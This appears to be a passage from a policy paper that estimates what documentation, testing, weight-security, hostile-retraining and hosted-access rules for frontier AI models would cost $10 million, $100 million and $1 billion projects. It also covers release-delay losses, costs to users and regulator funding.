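| **Documents and reports** | | | | |
| Documents and quality system | Flat sum | $389,000 | Fixed | Sourced |
| Legal work | 1 person for a year | $216,000 | Running | Mixed |
| **Added for tests and review** | | | | |
| Evaluation staff | 4 people for 6 months at $350,000 a year | $700,000 | Fixed | Mixed |
| Outside review | 60 days at $3,000, plus $32,000 in fees | $212,000 | Fixed | Mixed |
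| Computing for tests | 9 models, 9 sets of tasks, 8 repeats | $320,000 | Fixed | Sourced |
| Weight protection, set-up | Defence contractor's cost | $2,700,000 | Fixed | Stand-in |
| Weight protection, upkeep | The same | $490,000 | Running | Stand-in |
| Hostile retraining | 1% of project cost | $100,000 per $10 million | Grows | Assumed |
| **Added for hosted access** | | | | |
| Security review of the service | Average of 13 cloud providers | $954,000 | Fixed | Stand-in |
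| Core team | 4 people for a year at $350,000 | $1,400,000 | Running | Mixed |
| Chips for hosting | 24 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour | $526,000 per $10 million | Grows | Mixed |
| Identity checks | 1,000 users at $100 | $100,000 per $10 million | Grows | Assumed |
| Log review | 100,000 conversations at $0.60 | $60,000 per $10 million | Grows | Stand-in, assumed quantity |

An allowance of 1 per cent for hostile retraining gives the middle project $1 million, the sum OpenAI imagined an attacker spending on gpt-oss. The chip price comes from the same article as the cost of test computing.

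### What each project would pay

| Rules | $10 million project | $100 million project | $1 billion project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | $0.6 million (6%) | $0.6 million (0.6%) | $0.6 million (0.06%) |
| Tests and outside review | $5.1 million (51%) | $6.0 million (6%) | $15.0 million (1.5%) |
| A year of hosted access | $8.2 million (82%) | $15.2 million (15%) | $85.9 million (8.6%) |

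For the middle project under the second set of rules, the formula gives:

($4.32 million + $1 million + $0.71 million) / $100 million ≈ 6%

The fixed and running costs in that sum come to about $5 million, whatever the size of the project. That is 50 per cent of a $10 million project, 5 per cent of a $100 million project and 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion project. The cost that grows with the model adds another 1 per cent for each project, which is a very small part of the smallest project's compliance bill but two thirds of the largest one's.

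The same effect explains some high percentages in the debate over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission estimated that certifying an AI system would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10 to 14 per cent of its development cost, according to the ethics-audit study. The percentages are high because the system cost only about €165,000 to develop. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000, and of up to 17 per cent, for some systems and models. These percentages are a poor guide to the relative cost of compliance for a frontier project.

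*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the few developers a frontier rule would cover can absorb its costs. The example supports this for the $1 billion project, but a laboratory with $10 million would have to raise another $5 million before it could publish.

Rules that require only documents look cheap, partly because nobody checks the work. RAND, an American research institute, studied security rules in several industries and found that self-assessment was not enough. Defence contractors, for instance, were allowed to assess their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that they did not consistently apply the required controls.

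### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the compliance share for tests and outside review.

| Change | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| The weights are already well protected | 19% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Weight protection costs three times as much | 115% | 12% | 2.1% |
| Outside review takes 250 days | 57% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
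| Twice as many evaluation staff | 58% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| The tests use ten unpublished flaws at $100,000 each | 61% | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Hostile retraining costs 5% of the project | 55% | 10% | 5.5% |

Weight protection matters most for the smallest project, and its cost estimate is also the least reliable. An open-weight developer might reasonably resent paying $2.7 million to guard a file it plans to give away a few months later, but the equipment and habits would still be useful for its next model. If three models shared the set-up cost, the smallest project's compliance share would fall from 51 to 33 per cent.

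The cost of the required security could also exceed any of these budgets. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that data centres able to keep out the most capable state attackers would take tens of billions of dollars and government help. A law requiring such protection from every covered developer would in effect forbid even the $1 billion project.

For the largest project, the cost of hostile retraining matters more than anything else in the table. One serious attempt may cost much less than 1 per cent of a $1 billion budget, but a regulator could ask for several attempts in different fields. More days of outside review would barely change the share of the budget spent on compliance, so a large developer has little financial reason to keep reviews as short as the one at OpenAI. But longer reviews are worth the money only if reviewers have better access. In experiments by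 Goyal and colleagues, extra data and computing improved fairness audits most, while access to a model's inner layers was decisive for catching a developer that reported false answers.

### The size at which the rules become hard to bear

There is no natural limit to what a developer can afford. If a tenth of the budget counts as hard to bear and a twentieth as uncomfortable, the example gives these project sizes:

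| Rules | Share reaches 10% at | Share reaches 5% at |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | $6 million | $12 million |
| Tests and outside review | $56 million | $126 million |
| Tests and outside review, weights already protected | $20 million | $46 million |
| Hosted access, if users pay for the chips | $100 million | $308 million |

On the same assumptions, a project that reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million to $35 million, and testing and new weight protection together would take 15 to 22 per cent of that. A project at 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $245 million to $350 million, and the same measures would take about 3 per cent or less.

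A threshold of 10^26 therefore spares the developers who would struggle most, though it also misses most of the open models that have worried officials so far. A government that wants to test smaller open models could reduce the burden by providing secure storage for the weights until the tests are finished, because weight protection accounts for over 60 per cent of the smallest project's bill. Paying for the outside review would also help, but it would save little.

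### Months of delay

Tests can also delay a release while competitors catch up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated it. A finished model therefore loses value during the delay.

Suppose a model is worth what the project cost on the day it is finished. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware progress alone cuts the value of AI chips by 28 per cent a year. If the model lost value only that fast, a month's delay would cost 2.7 per cent of the project's cost. But better training methods and new competitors also reduce its value. Assuming that its value halves every six months is not extreme in a market where open models catch up within half a year. At that rate, a month's delay would cost 11 per cent.

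| Project | One month's delay | Three months' delay | Tests and outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.3–1.1 million | $0.8–2.9 million | $5.1 million |
| $100 million | $2.7–11 million | $7.9–29 million | $6.0 million |
| $1 billion | $27–109 million | $79–293 million | $15.0 million |

For the largest project, even one month of delay at the slower rate costs more than all the tests and protection together. Its result therefore depends most on the assumption about delay, while the smallest project is more affected by the direct cost of compliance. A large developer would gain more from a firm deadline for the regulator than from a discount on the review.

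The delay a rule causes depends on when testing happens. Three reviewers need about a month to do 60 days' work, but they could do much of it on unfinished versions of the model while training continues, so that only the final checks would delay release. Axios reports that some evaluators already want testing moved into the training period, because a model can cause harm before it is released. At present, though, the pressure is mostly to shorten testing, and some testers say they get days with a new model where they used to get weeks.

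Queues are harder to plan for. RAND found that FedRAMP struggled to keep up with the number of cloud providers seeking authorisation, and that some agencies used unauthorised services in the meantime. If an AI licensing office fell behind in the same way, customers could download a foreign model.

The estimates probably overstate the loss to open-weight developers who publish for reputation or to sell something else and do not expect the model to earn back its cost. Part of the loss is also intended, since the delay gives defenders time to repair their software.

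### Who pays for hosting

Hosting accounts for more than half of the largest project's bill under the strictest rules. A developer that publishes its weights can leave this expense to others. Under hosted access, the developer must rent the chips itself, but it can also charge for their use.

If users pay exactly what the chips cost, the compliance share falls to 76 per cent for the smallest project, 10 per cent for the middle one and 3.3 per cent for the largest. If they pay twice as much, the largest project ends up $19 million ahead after compliance costs, and a project of about $280 million breaks even. The smallest would still spend 71 per cent of its budget on compliance. These figures assume that the developer sells its full capacity. If it sold only half at the higher price, it would just cover the cost of the chips.

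A large developer might therefore prefer the strictest rules to the middle set. If it cannot publish its model for a year, it is the only seller of that model and avoids the price competition that published models face. Regulators should be wary when a large company volunteers for such a rule, and should not assume that a small one can recover its costs this way.

### Costs that fall on users and taxpayers

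None of these budgets includes losses to people who would have used the weights. Some of those losses would be small, because a customer who only wants to adapt a model can often use hosted fine-tuning. Egler found that an automated check of a fine-tuning job cost about $1, while the job itself cost $120 on average. The check would therefore add less than 1 per cent to the customer's cost, though it misses many malicious jobs.

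Users who must run the model privately have no such substitute. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals, law firms and factories would each have gained $20,000 in a year from a private copy. Together they would lose $20 million, more than the largest developer pays for tests and review and four times what the smallest pays. The loss depends on how popular the model is and hardly at all on what it cost to make, so users of a cheap but useful model could lose more than its developer spent making it.

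If a ban on publishing gpt-oss-120b had cost users only one dollar for each of its three million monthly downloads, the total would have been $36 million a year. But downloads outnumber users, and some users would have lost little by switching to another open model.

Governments would also need money to check what developers tell them. IFP estimates that CAISI has about $15 million a year and would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. Most of that work goes beyond reviewing individual releases. A more limited centre that could run basic evaluations would cost $26 million. If ten developers shared that cost equally, each would pay $2.6 million a year, about a quarter of the smallest project's budget.
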